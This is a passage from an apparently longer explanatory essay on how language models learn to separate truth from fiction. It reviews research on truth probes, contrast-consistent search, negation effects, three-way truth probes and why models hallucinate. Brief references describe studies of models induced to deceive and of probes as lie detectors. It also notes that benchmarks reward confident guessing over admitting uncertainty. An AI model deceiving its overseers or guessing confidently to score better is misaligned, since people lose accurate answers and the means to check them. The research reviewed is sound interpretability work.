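- Responsiveness to correction: when the system learns that an author made up a memoir, does it treat that book differently and leave its view of honest memoirs alone?
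- Reference: does anything in its training, or in its relation to a community, make its concept one of fiction rather than of dramatic scenes or unfamiliar names, so that a wrong label counts as a mistake?

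## How predicting text can teach a model to separate true from false

A base model learns by predicting text, whether that text is an encyclopaedia, a lie or a novel, so it will learn about truth only if truth helps it predict what comes next. Truth can often help, because some writers are more reliable than others. A writer who gets one fact right will probably get the next one right too, and someone who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most people to say that the Earth is flat.

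### What one true statement is worth

Imagine a collection of documents that each answer two questions, such as what the capital of France is and what Churchill's nationality was. Each question has 100 possible answers, one of them correct. Half the documents are reliable and always give the correct answer. In the other half, the writer picks each answer at random from the 100.

Suppose a model has memorised the correct answers but ignores the first statement when it predicts the second. The best probability it can give to the correct second answer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505.

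A better model also uses the first statement. If that statement is true, the document is reliable with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.99, because unreliable writers rarely give the correct answer by chance. The probability that the second answer is correct also rises to about 0.99. The error on a correct second answer, measured as −log₂ p, falls from 0.986 bits to 0.014, a reduction of about 0.97 bits.

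A false first statement also helps the model, because it proves that the document is unreliable. The probability of the correct second answer then drops to 0.01, and the probability of each wrong answer doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, so the model saves exactly one bit whenever a wrong answer follows. A lucky guess in an unreliable document will sometimes mislead the model, but averaged over all the documents, it saves about 0.92 bits on the second answer. Training to reduce prediction error therefore rewards a model for detecting whether the first statement was true.

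### A network with one layer

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) recreates this situation in the training data of small networks. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer. A fraction ρ of the examples are reliable, and the rest have random answers. If the number of possible answers is very large, knowing whether an example is reliable lowers the average loss on the second answer by −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits. This is one bit when ρ is 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

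Even the smaller incentive was enough for a model to learn to separate true from false. In the main experiment, a transformer with a single layer learned 512 subjects and their answers from data in which 99 per cent of examples were reliable. It memorised the answers within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples. At that stage it assigned the correct second answer a probability near 1, even straight after a false statement. At around 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly detect from the activations whether the first statement was true. At roughly the same time, the network stopped predicting a correct answer after a false one. This order makes sense, because the network can't check an answer until it has memorised the correct one.

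A simplified version of the network shows how the check works. When it reads "France", the network adds a marker for the expected answer, Paris, and subtracts a marker for France. When it then reads "Paris", it adds the marker for France and subtracts the one for Paris, so the markers cancel. If the text has "Rome" instead, the network adds Italy and subtracts Rome, which leaves four markers. If each has length 1, their combined length is √4 = 2.

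The network then divides the whole activation by its length, a step called normalisation. Suppose the rest of the activation also has length 2 and includes a signal of size 1 for the next answer. After a true statement, the signal becomes 1/2 = 0.5. After a false one, the total length is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, so the signal shrinks to about 0.35. The network therefore predicts more confidently after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear probe can separate true from false at the answer token of this simplified network with normalisation, but not without it.

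In this experiment, the probe detects whether the answer in the text matches the one the network memorised. The network memorised the most common answer for each subject in its training text, so "true" here means "agrees with the most common answer in that text".

### Evidence from ordinary text and larger models

The incentive to separate true from false depends on true statements clustering in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this clustering in 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled 71,274 mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 per cent were false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weaker support than it seems, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a minister did not resign therefore contains a "false"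 event, and denials may cluster for reasons unrelated to the writer's reliability.

The tests on language models are more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers with up to nine layers on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. These models also memorised facts before they separated true from false. In Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on ordinary text, the correct answer to the next sentence was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Steering the model along a truth direction made the correct answer more probable again, even after false sentences.

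They also examined Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developer, EleutherAI, released copies saved throughout training. Each test text contained four statements, and the probe had to classify the context before the last statement as true or false.

| Training step | Final statements completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
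| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, with the probe starting to improve while the model is still memorising, perhaps because real training keeps introducing new facts. The researchers found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. Their one-layer network shows that prediction can produce a truth direction, but larger models may develop one differently.

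### Why Hogwarts looks true

Hogwarts is the school of magic in J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels. A text that correctly names Dumbledore as its headmaster will probably also be right that the pupils play Quidditch, a sport played on flying broomsticks. If we replaced France and Paris with Hogwarts and Dumbledore, the one-layer network would still memorise the answer, the markers would still cancel, and the probe would still classify the statement as true. A model can learn from co-occurrence that the claims about Hogwarts belong together and that the claims about France belong together, but not which set describes the real world.

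A toy experiment in Andreas (2022), *Language Models as Agent Models*, has the same gap. Andreas imagined an encyclopaedia with three types of author. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes both, even where they conflict. He trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 short articles without author labels. By the fifth token of a new article, a linear probe on the network's activations could identify the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activation for the first type, 89 per cent of the articles it generated were consistent with that type's beliefs. The network had learned to distinguish and imitate the authors, but nothing in the encyclopaedia made one set of beliefs more correct than the other.

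True claims might still have an advantage if they are easier to learn than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with 5,000 mathematics problems that each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every error that could have occurred. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent.

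The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability when the alternatives were random errors. Smaller models showed no preference for it. When the alternative followed the consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent at every model size, and most of the shortfall from 50 per cent arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Further tests on models with up to 3 billion weights gave about 55 per cent for random errors and 50 per cent for consistent ones. The usual method, which compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, would have made the preference look much stronger. The 86-million-weight model gave the correct solution the higher probability in 87 per cent of those comparisons, partly because it had split the remaining probability among many different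 errors.

Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, models preferred the original in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. In the mathematics experiments, however, models slightly preferred the truth to one kind of consistent error. The models were also small and had no clues about where a text came from. Even so, the results suggest that prediction does little to filter out falsehoods that are consistent with each other, like the many in a long fantasy series.

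Unlike the text in these experiments, real text describes the actual world in more kinds of sources than it does any one fictional world. Facts about London appear in news reports, maps, textbooks and the Harry Potter novels, in which Harry catches his train at King's Cross, while facts about Hogwarts appear mainly in the novels and in writing about them. Lewis argued that facts about the actual world carry over into a story unless the story overrides them. Training on many kinds of text may therefore favor a model that represents one large set of claims about the actual world and smaller sets for particular stories. The claims about the actual world might then be distinguishable because the most texts share them. But popular myths are widely shared too, and none of these experiments tests the idea.

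### Sources, authors and personas

Information about who wrote a text could help a model tell these groups of claims apart. Researchers took an interest in this partly because early language models readily repeated popular falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) used 817 questions that people often answer wrongly to test for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers a model gives because they are common in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror."

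Some of the questions concerned fiction. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. Another of its answers was to invite a suspected vampire into your home and stake them. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true only if it was literally true of the real world, so neither counted. Both are correct or nearly correct according to some stories, so the model had reproduced something from its training text but used it to answer a question about the real world.

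The best model gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if they were better at imitating people. The researchers chose many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the scores don't measure how often it made such errors in ordinary use.

Andreas saw a hopeful sign in a result from Lin and colleagues. About 38 per cent of GPT-3's answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20 per cent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts gave away any answers. Andreas concluded that a model infers what kind of author is writing and continues as that author would. But Lin and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt had no significant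 effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was only 21 per cent with the professor prompt. They counted "no comment" as truthful, so the professor prompt may mainly have led the model to give more noncommittal answers.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) extended the idea from individual authors to groups. Reliable sources tend to share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could represent these shared features as a truthful persona and apply it to a source even on subjects it has never seen that source write about. If a medical agency and a newspaper sound alike and agree about vaccines, the model might expect them to agree about the climate too.

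In tests on Alpaca, a post-trained model, a linear probe that saw only the activations for a question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the model's answer would be truthful. Alpaca was then trained further on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested on unrelated ones. Human judges rated 32 per cent of its answers truthful before this training and 58 per cent after it. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 7 per cent, and training on ordinary trivia didn't improve it.

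The results were less clear on a separate set of questions about misconceptions. Truthful training raised the score from 54 to 59 per cent, a gain well within the margin of error of about ten points, but untruthful training lowered it to 31. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may have come from its format, since many of its questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often correct.

The team also trained small transformers on arithmetic attributed to invented authors. Each operation had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the team picked one at random to count as true. In one version of the data, some authors mostly used the true meanings and others mostly used the false ones. The model predicted that an author who had been truthful about three operations would be truthful about a fourth. In the other version, each author was right about a different mixture of operations,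 and the model predicted that the most truthful author would be wrong about the fourth.

Probes on the model from the first version could recover both the true and the false answer before it wrote anything, whichever author it was imitating. It seems to have worked out both answers and then chosen between them. A model that did the same with stories could keep both Tolkien's answer and the real-world answer available. But the researchers chose the true meanings at random, so the truthful persona was just a group of authors who agreed with one another, and devoted Harry Potter fans would form the same kind of persona.

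Truthfulness does not always decline as models get larger. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jason Wei and others which found that it starts to rise again once models become large enough. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a truth direction can arise without any differences in style between reliable and unreliable authors. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, found that simple rules could score 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators produced a new version, and *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that models scored about the same on both, which suggests that they had not been relying on the flaw. *Truth Knows No Language* tested 12 open models on translated questions. The models were most truthful in English and least truthful in Basque, but the gaps between languages were smaller than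 the researchers had expected.

### What novels add

Style can reveal a text's genre as well as its source. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT, Google's 2018 model, to find out what a model learns from fiction. BERT differs slightly from models that predict only the next token, because it fills in a hidden word from the words on both sides. One version was trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels from the website Smashwords.

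| Training text | Hidden words guessed in new Wikipedia articles | Hidden words guessed in new novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 54% |
| Wikipedia and novels | 63% | 66% |

Training on novels made the model much better at predicting other novels, saving about one bit per word. It made the model slightly less accurate on Wikipedia, although the version trained on novels was also trained on fewer Wikipedia articles. Even on Wikipedia, that version was better at predicting some words, including pronouns such as "you", "she" and "him", verbs of thought such as "know" and "want", and words for possibilities such as "could" and "would". It was worse at predicting some personal names, including "Michelle" and "Ronnie".

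Roland and So also had both versions generate text. The Wikipedia version's text was about elections, sports results and chart positions. About half of the sentences from the fiction version contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters did or thought. The researchers then found, for each of 50 authors, the passage in a new novel where training on fiction had improved predictions most. All 50 passages had more than one character, and most came at a turning point in the plot. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and realises that he wants to argue with her.

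BERT learned from novels to follow people through a text and to predict what they might say, want or believe about one another. A model needs these skills to keep track of what is true in a story, especially when a character is lying or mistaken. The experiment doesn't show that BERT recognised that these people were invented. BERT could write novel-like sentences, so it had picked up many of the features that usually distinguish novels from encyclopaedias, but Searle pointed out that no such feature makes a text fiction.

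Writing about books can show that a story is fiction when its style does not. Encyclopaedias call Frodo a fictional character, reviewers complain about implausible plots, and library catalogues put novels under their own heading. Such texts connect a group of claims about Middle-earth with an author, a publication date and the word "fictional". They resemble the corrections Kuhn's Johnny got from his father, except that they are scattered through the model's training text.

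A few labels might teach a model a lot about what is true if it has already grouped the claims that belong together. One sentence that calls Hogwarts fictional could then affect everything the model has learned about the school. Andreas mentions that programs that learn grammar from unlabelled text similarly improve dramatically when researchers label even a few dozen examples. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fact-checking websites could provide such labels for truth and falsehood. Researchers could test this directly by training one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with all discussion of fiction removed, but neither paper includes such an experiment.

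### Why accurate text still produces errors

A model can separate fact from fiction and still say false things. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a base model would do so even if its training text contained no errors at all. Their argument links writing to a yes-or-no test. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. Half the cases in the test are valid texts from the training distribution, and the other half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, which accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

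error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. It is the difference between the share of training text that gets a probability above 1/|E| and the share of the model's own output that does. For base models δ is usually small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its prediction error just by rescaling its probabilities.

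The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply errors in what the model writes. Suppose it accepts a tenth of the erroneous texts. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. Suppose instead that the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of the training distribution. A calibrated model must then put a tenth of its probability on texts below the cut-off. Valid texts below the cut-off can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total probability, so the rest of that tenth goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid and erroneous texts each make up half of the test.

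Birthdays illustrate the result. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid replies to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If a calibrated model misclassifies a quarter of the cases, at least 49 per cent of its replies will be wrong. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so the model can only memorise them. Kalai and Vempala had already derived a minimum error rate for such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

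Kalai and colleagues don't think such errors are inevitable for every system, since a model could say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Post-training can encourage this and also reduces some misconceptions that models copy from people. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits uncertainty. A made-up birthday is therefore poor evidence that a model has confused fact with fiction. Presenting the Three Laws of Robotics as real rules is much better evidence, because the model has learned a claim from fiction and applied it to the real world.

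If |V|/|E| is tiny, the inequality also implies that a well-calibrated base model that writes accurately must be able to sort valid texts from erroneous ones. For example, if the model makes errors in only 4 per cent of its output, its probabilities must misclassify at most about 2 per cent of the test cases. The proof works for any division of plausible texts into valid and erroneous, so valid does not have to mean true of the world. For questions about Tolkien's plot, we could count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as valid and "Gandalf carried the One Ring to Mordor" as an error.

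## Reading truth from a model's activations

A language model's predictions reflect how people write as well as what is true. LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, continues "China is not a country in" with "Asia". It also assigns a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". Marks and Tegmark (2023) report both examples in *The Geometry of Truth*, where they look for truth in the model's activations instead. Much of the later work on truth probes builds on their method or criticises it.

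### A truth probe, step by step

To build a truth probe, researchers need true and false statements that differ in little else. Marks and Tegmark used 1,496 statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", 354 about the meanings of Spanish words, and 3,960 that compare two numbers. The statements are simple and uncontroversial, so the model has probably learned the facts. True and false statements on a topic follow the same template, so the probe can't rely on differences in style.

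The researchers then run each statement through the model and record one activation. Marks and Tegmark took it from layer 13, at the full stop. A true and a false statement about Zagreb end in different words, "Croatia" and "Japan", so an activation recorded at the last word would partly reflect which word it was. The full stop is the same in both, so any difference there must come from information the model has carried forward. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found that without the full stop, the average AUROC across six models was 0.534 before the first layer had calculated anything, when it should have been 0.5.

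To find the direction, Marks and Tegmark average the activations of the true statements and those of the false ones, then subtract the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 3), the direction would be (2, 0, −1). They call this mass-mean probing. The more common method, logistic regression, searches for the weights that best separate the true training statements from the false ones. It can change the direction to compensate for some other property that varies among the statements, which separates those statements better but reflects less accurately how the model encodes truth.

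The probe then has to classify statements on a new topic. Probes fitted only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with at least 92 per cent accuracy, and the two topics seem to have little in common apart from truth. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims. These probes did poorly on most of the factual statements, so the truth probes were detecting more than plausible wording.

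In the last step, an intervention, Marks and Tegmark gave the model several translations marked TRUE or FALSE and a final one for it to mark. While the model processed the final statement, they added the truth direction to a small group of activations or subtracted it. In the table, 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally marks true ones, or the reverse.

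| Text used to find the direction | Effect of making false statements seem true | Effect of making true statements seem false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In the strongest case, steering took the model from marking true statements TRUE with an average probability of 77 per cent to marking them FALSE with a probability of 92 per cent. Marks and Tegmark describe the effect of the direction for likely text as much smaller, but it was 0.61, not far below the 0.72 for cities. Steering may therefore work partly by making a statement seem plausible.

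### Looking for truth without labels

Marks and Tegmark needed statements labeled as true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, because people can't label statements they can't check. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

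The method turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". It records an activation for each and subtracts the average activation for texts with the same answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the words "yes" and "no". The probe converts the two activations into probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training then adjusts its weights to minimise

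(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which of the two resulting groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

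Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe fitted with labels. Burns and colleagues then placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on the same model held up, at 83.8 per cent, so the activations still contained information that the model's answers no longer reflected.

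Properties other than truth also fit the formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of dividing the questions into two groups fits it perfectly. For example, a probe could set p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 for every question with an even number of words, and do the reverse for the others. The total would be zero, although the probe had learned nothing about truth. In practice, the property the method finds depends on which one stands out most in the activations.

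Farquhar and colleagues showed this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another version, the prompt gave the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes detected her opinion instead of the reviewer's. Fiction makes this problem worse, because novels are full of characters with opinions. A search without labels could find what Sherlock Holmes believes instead of what the model has learned about the world.

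### Why "not" can reverse a probe

A probe trained on labelled statements won't learn Alice's opinion in place of the truth, but it can still learn some other property that coincides with truth in those statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method of Burns and colleagues and a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. According to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, both failed to generalise in very basic ways on LLaMA-30B. Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on statements containing the word "not".

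Marks and Tegmark found the same weakness. The direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. Four statements show how this could happen.

| Statement | True? | Do the two places belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

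Truth and association always coincide in statements without "not", so a probe trained only on such statements can't distinguish the two. If it learns association, it will get every negated statement wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer network had the same limitation, since it checked only whether the answer matched the one it had memorised.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failure with two directions. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the other reverses when "not" appears. Both can be calculated from a truth direction for ordinary statements, *a*, and another for negated ones, *n*. The general direction is *a* + *n*, and the one that reverses is *a* − *n*.

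Suppose that *a* is (1, 2) and *n* is (1, −2). A probe with the weights (1, 2) scores true ordinary statements 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 points higher than false ones. For negated statements, the difference is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so true statements score lower. A probe with the weights *a* + *n* = (2, 0) scores true statements 2 points higher in both cases.

Vicidomini measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A direction fitted on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new ones and 0.079 on negated ones. A score that far below chance (0.5) is a sign that the information is still present but the direction ranks false statements above true ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly warns that, in models that researchers have induced to deceive, a score below chance doesn't by itself show that the truth has disappeared from the activations. The general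 direction scored 0.954 on Vicidomini's negated statements. *Truth is universal*, a summary of Bürger and colleagues' work on the Alignment Forum, reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that the general direction separated true from false perfectly, with and without "not", in the much larger Qwen3-32B.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes fitted on ordinary statements about cities classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction only about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 per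 cent. In later layers, the general direction explained more, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern reflects a stage in the model's computation. The model may first detect whether Paris and France go together and process "not" a few layers later.

### When errors look like correct recall

Testing a probe on negated statements rules out one property it might be tracking instead of truth, but others remain. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if language models have beliefs, these methods are unlikely to detect them, for conceptual as well as practical reasons. A probe learns whatever property separates the statements it is given, and that property may not be truth. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

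A probe might also detect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, whether or not what it learned is correct. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) with 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of them correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer, then measured how much its predictions changed.

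Cheang and colleagues called an error an associated hallucination if the predictions changed more than they did on average for correct answers. For instance, a model might say that Obama was born in Chicago because his name often appears with that city. They called the rest unassociated. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might guess that she was born in Portland, and blocking her name would change its predictions little. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well three methods separated each kind from correct answers, measured by AUROC.

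| Method | Associated, LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated, LLaMA-3-8B | Associated, Mistral-7B | Unassociated, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probe did well when the model was guessing and much worse when it was drawing on a strong but misleading association. Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline to answer. It declined 82 per cent of new prompts when trained and tested on unassociated errors, but only 33 per cent when trained and tested on associated errors. Associated errors were also more common for famous subjects, which people are most likely to ask about.

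Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected errors in which the name had a strong influence. They acknowledge this, but they also found the same similarity when they altered other activations. More importantly, no probe can find a fact that the model has not learned. If Chicago is the only birthplace that a model associates with Obama, its activations may represent "Obama was born in Chicago" as true. The experiment is therefore good evidence that probes miss many falsehoods, but weaker evidence that models have no signal for truth. Even for associated errors, the probes on the final token did better than chance.

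Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that a model may encode the correct answer while it generates a wrong one, according to *Not One Belief* (2026). They also found that the signal is concentrated in the tokens of the answer itself, and that probes fitted on one set of questions transfer poorly to others.

### Neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels classifies every statement as true or false, even one about a place that doesn't exist. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025, accepted by EMNLP in 2026), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the assumption that two labels are enough, along with two other assumptions behind earlier probes.

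They start from the idea that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, so less support for a statement always means more support for its denial. But a model may have no information for or against "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", since both names are made up.

They also reject the assumption that human labels match what a model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for classifying it as false. A probe that fits our labels may therefore reflect our knowledge more than the model's. A probe score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't read the activation.

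Finally, the researchers reject reading only the last token. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is not true or false until "Latvia" appears, and a model may not carry the relevant information through to the full stop. When they applied earlier probes to every token, the probes labelled words such as "the" and "city" as true or false with high confidence.

Their alternative definitions depend on *K*, the knowledge a model has acquired in training, and on how strongly *K* supports a statement φ:

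- φ is true for the model if P(φ | *K*), the support for φ, reaches a chosen threshold.
- φ is false if P(not φ | *K*), the support for its denial, reaches a threshold.
- φ is neither if both fall short.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. If a model's support for Riga being in Latvia is 0.95, the statement is true for that model. If its support for Staakess being in Marbate is 0.1 and its support for the denial is 0.2, the statement is neither true nor false for that model. The notation is borrowed from probability, but support for a statement and support for its denial don't have to add up to one.

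By these definitions, a false claim could be "true" for a model that had learned it from enough sources. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cannot directly measure support. They took their true and false statements from databases of cities, medicines and word meanings, and used made-up names in statements that should count as neither. Their experiments therefore still depend partly on the second assumption they criticise.

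Their probe, sAwMIL, learns which tokens to use. It treats all the tokens in a statement as a group and fits a classifier on the assumption that at least one token in each positive group matters. It then selects the highest-scoring tokens in the part of the statement that completes the claim, such as "Latvia", and fits a linear classifier to those. The researchers repeat this for each of three classes (true, false and neither), separating each class from the other two, and convert the three scores into probabilities.

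Conformal prediction can then measure the probe's uncertainty, using labelled statements reserved for this step. For each new statement, it produces a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent of the time. A single label is a confident answer, several labels indicate uncertainty, and an empty set means the statement is too unusual for the probe to classify.

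Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sAwMIL on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights. Earlier probes did moderately well on the topic they were fitted on but worse on new topics, and they often confidently labelled made-up statements as true or false. sAwMIL transferred best between topics. When asked directly, the models gave lopsided answers. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

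They also steered the models along each direction just before the answer and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer compared with a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's truth direction, 0.411 for the method of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.155 for the difference of averages used by Marks and Tegmark. So a direction can strongly influence a model's output even if it classifies statements on new topics less well.

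The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calculated how many independent directions the pair spans, which would be 1 if both lay on one line and is at most 2. For sAwMIL, it was 1.93. They conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

Familiarity could produce a similar result, though. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the first for truth and the second for familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and made-up ones at (0, −1). The direction to the true statements from the average of the other two groups is (1.5, 1), and the corresponding direction for false statements is (−1.5, 1). These directions are not opposites, even though truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line in this example.

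The made-up names also come from neither the real world nor published fiction, so the "neither" signal may only mean that the model doesn't recognise the names. The experiment doesn't show which label would go to a familiar statement from fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".

### Harder questions and different prompts

Most early studies used facts that a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues added arithmetic and counting, with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". They used four post-trained Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

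| Statements used to fit the probe | Statements used to test it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | Simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts | 0.96 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | New examples of the same kind | 0.82 |
| Two arithmetic operations | Three arithmetic operations | Below 0.65 |

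A probe fitted on single sums worked almost perfectly on geography, which is strong evidence for a shared truth direction. Probes transferred less well when the model had to keep track of several intermediate results. Missing information doesn't fully explain this on the counting task, since a probe fitted on lists of five cities reached 0.82. The cause is less clear for three-step arithmetic, because Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve the problems, and a model that can't work out the answer has no truth value to encode. Harder statements were also longer, so length may have affected the results.

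The direction also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. Probes fitted on single sums with such a question in the prompt then transferred perfectly to the simple facts. By contrast, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a direction from plain text also worked in chat format, where only the cut-off between true and false had moved.

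Probes also work better when the model knows the facts. In Vicidomini's tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.989 on 45 pairs of well-known facts. The score fell to 0.854 on 250 pairs from a more obscure collection. When tested on a sample of facts from that collection, the model could produce only 32 per cent of them itself.

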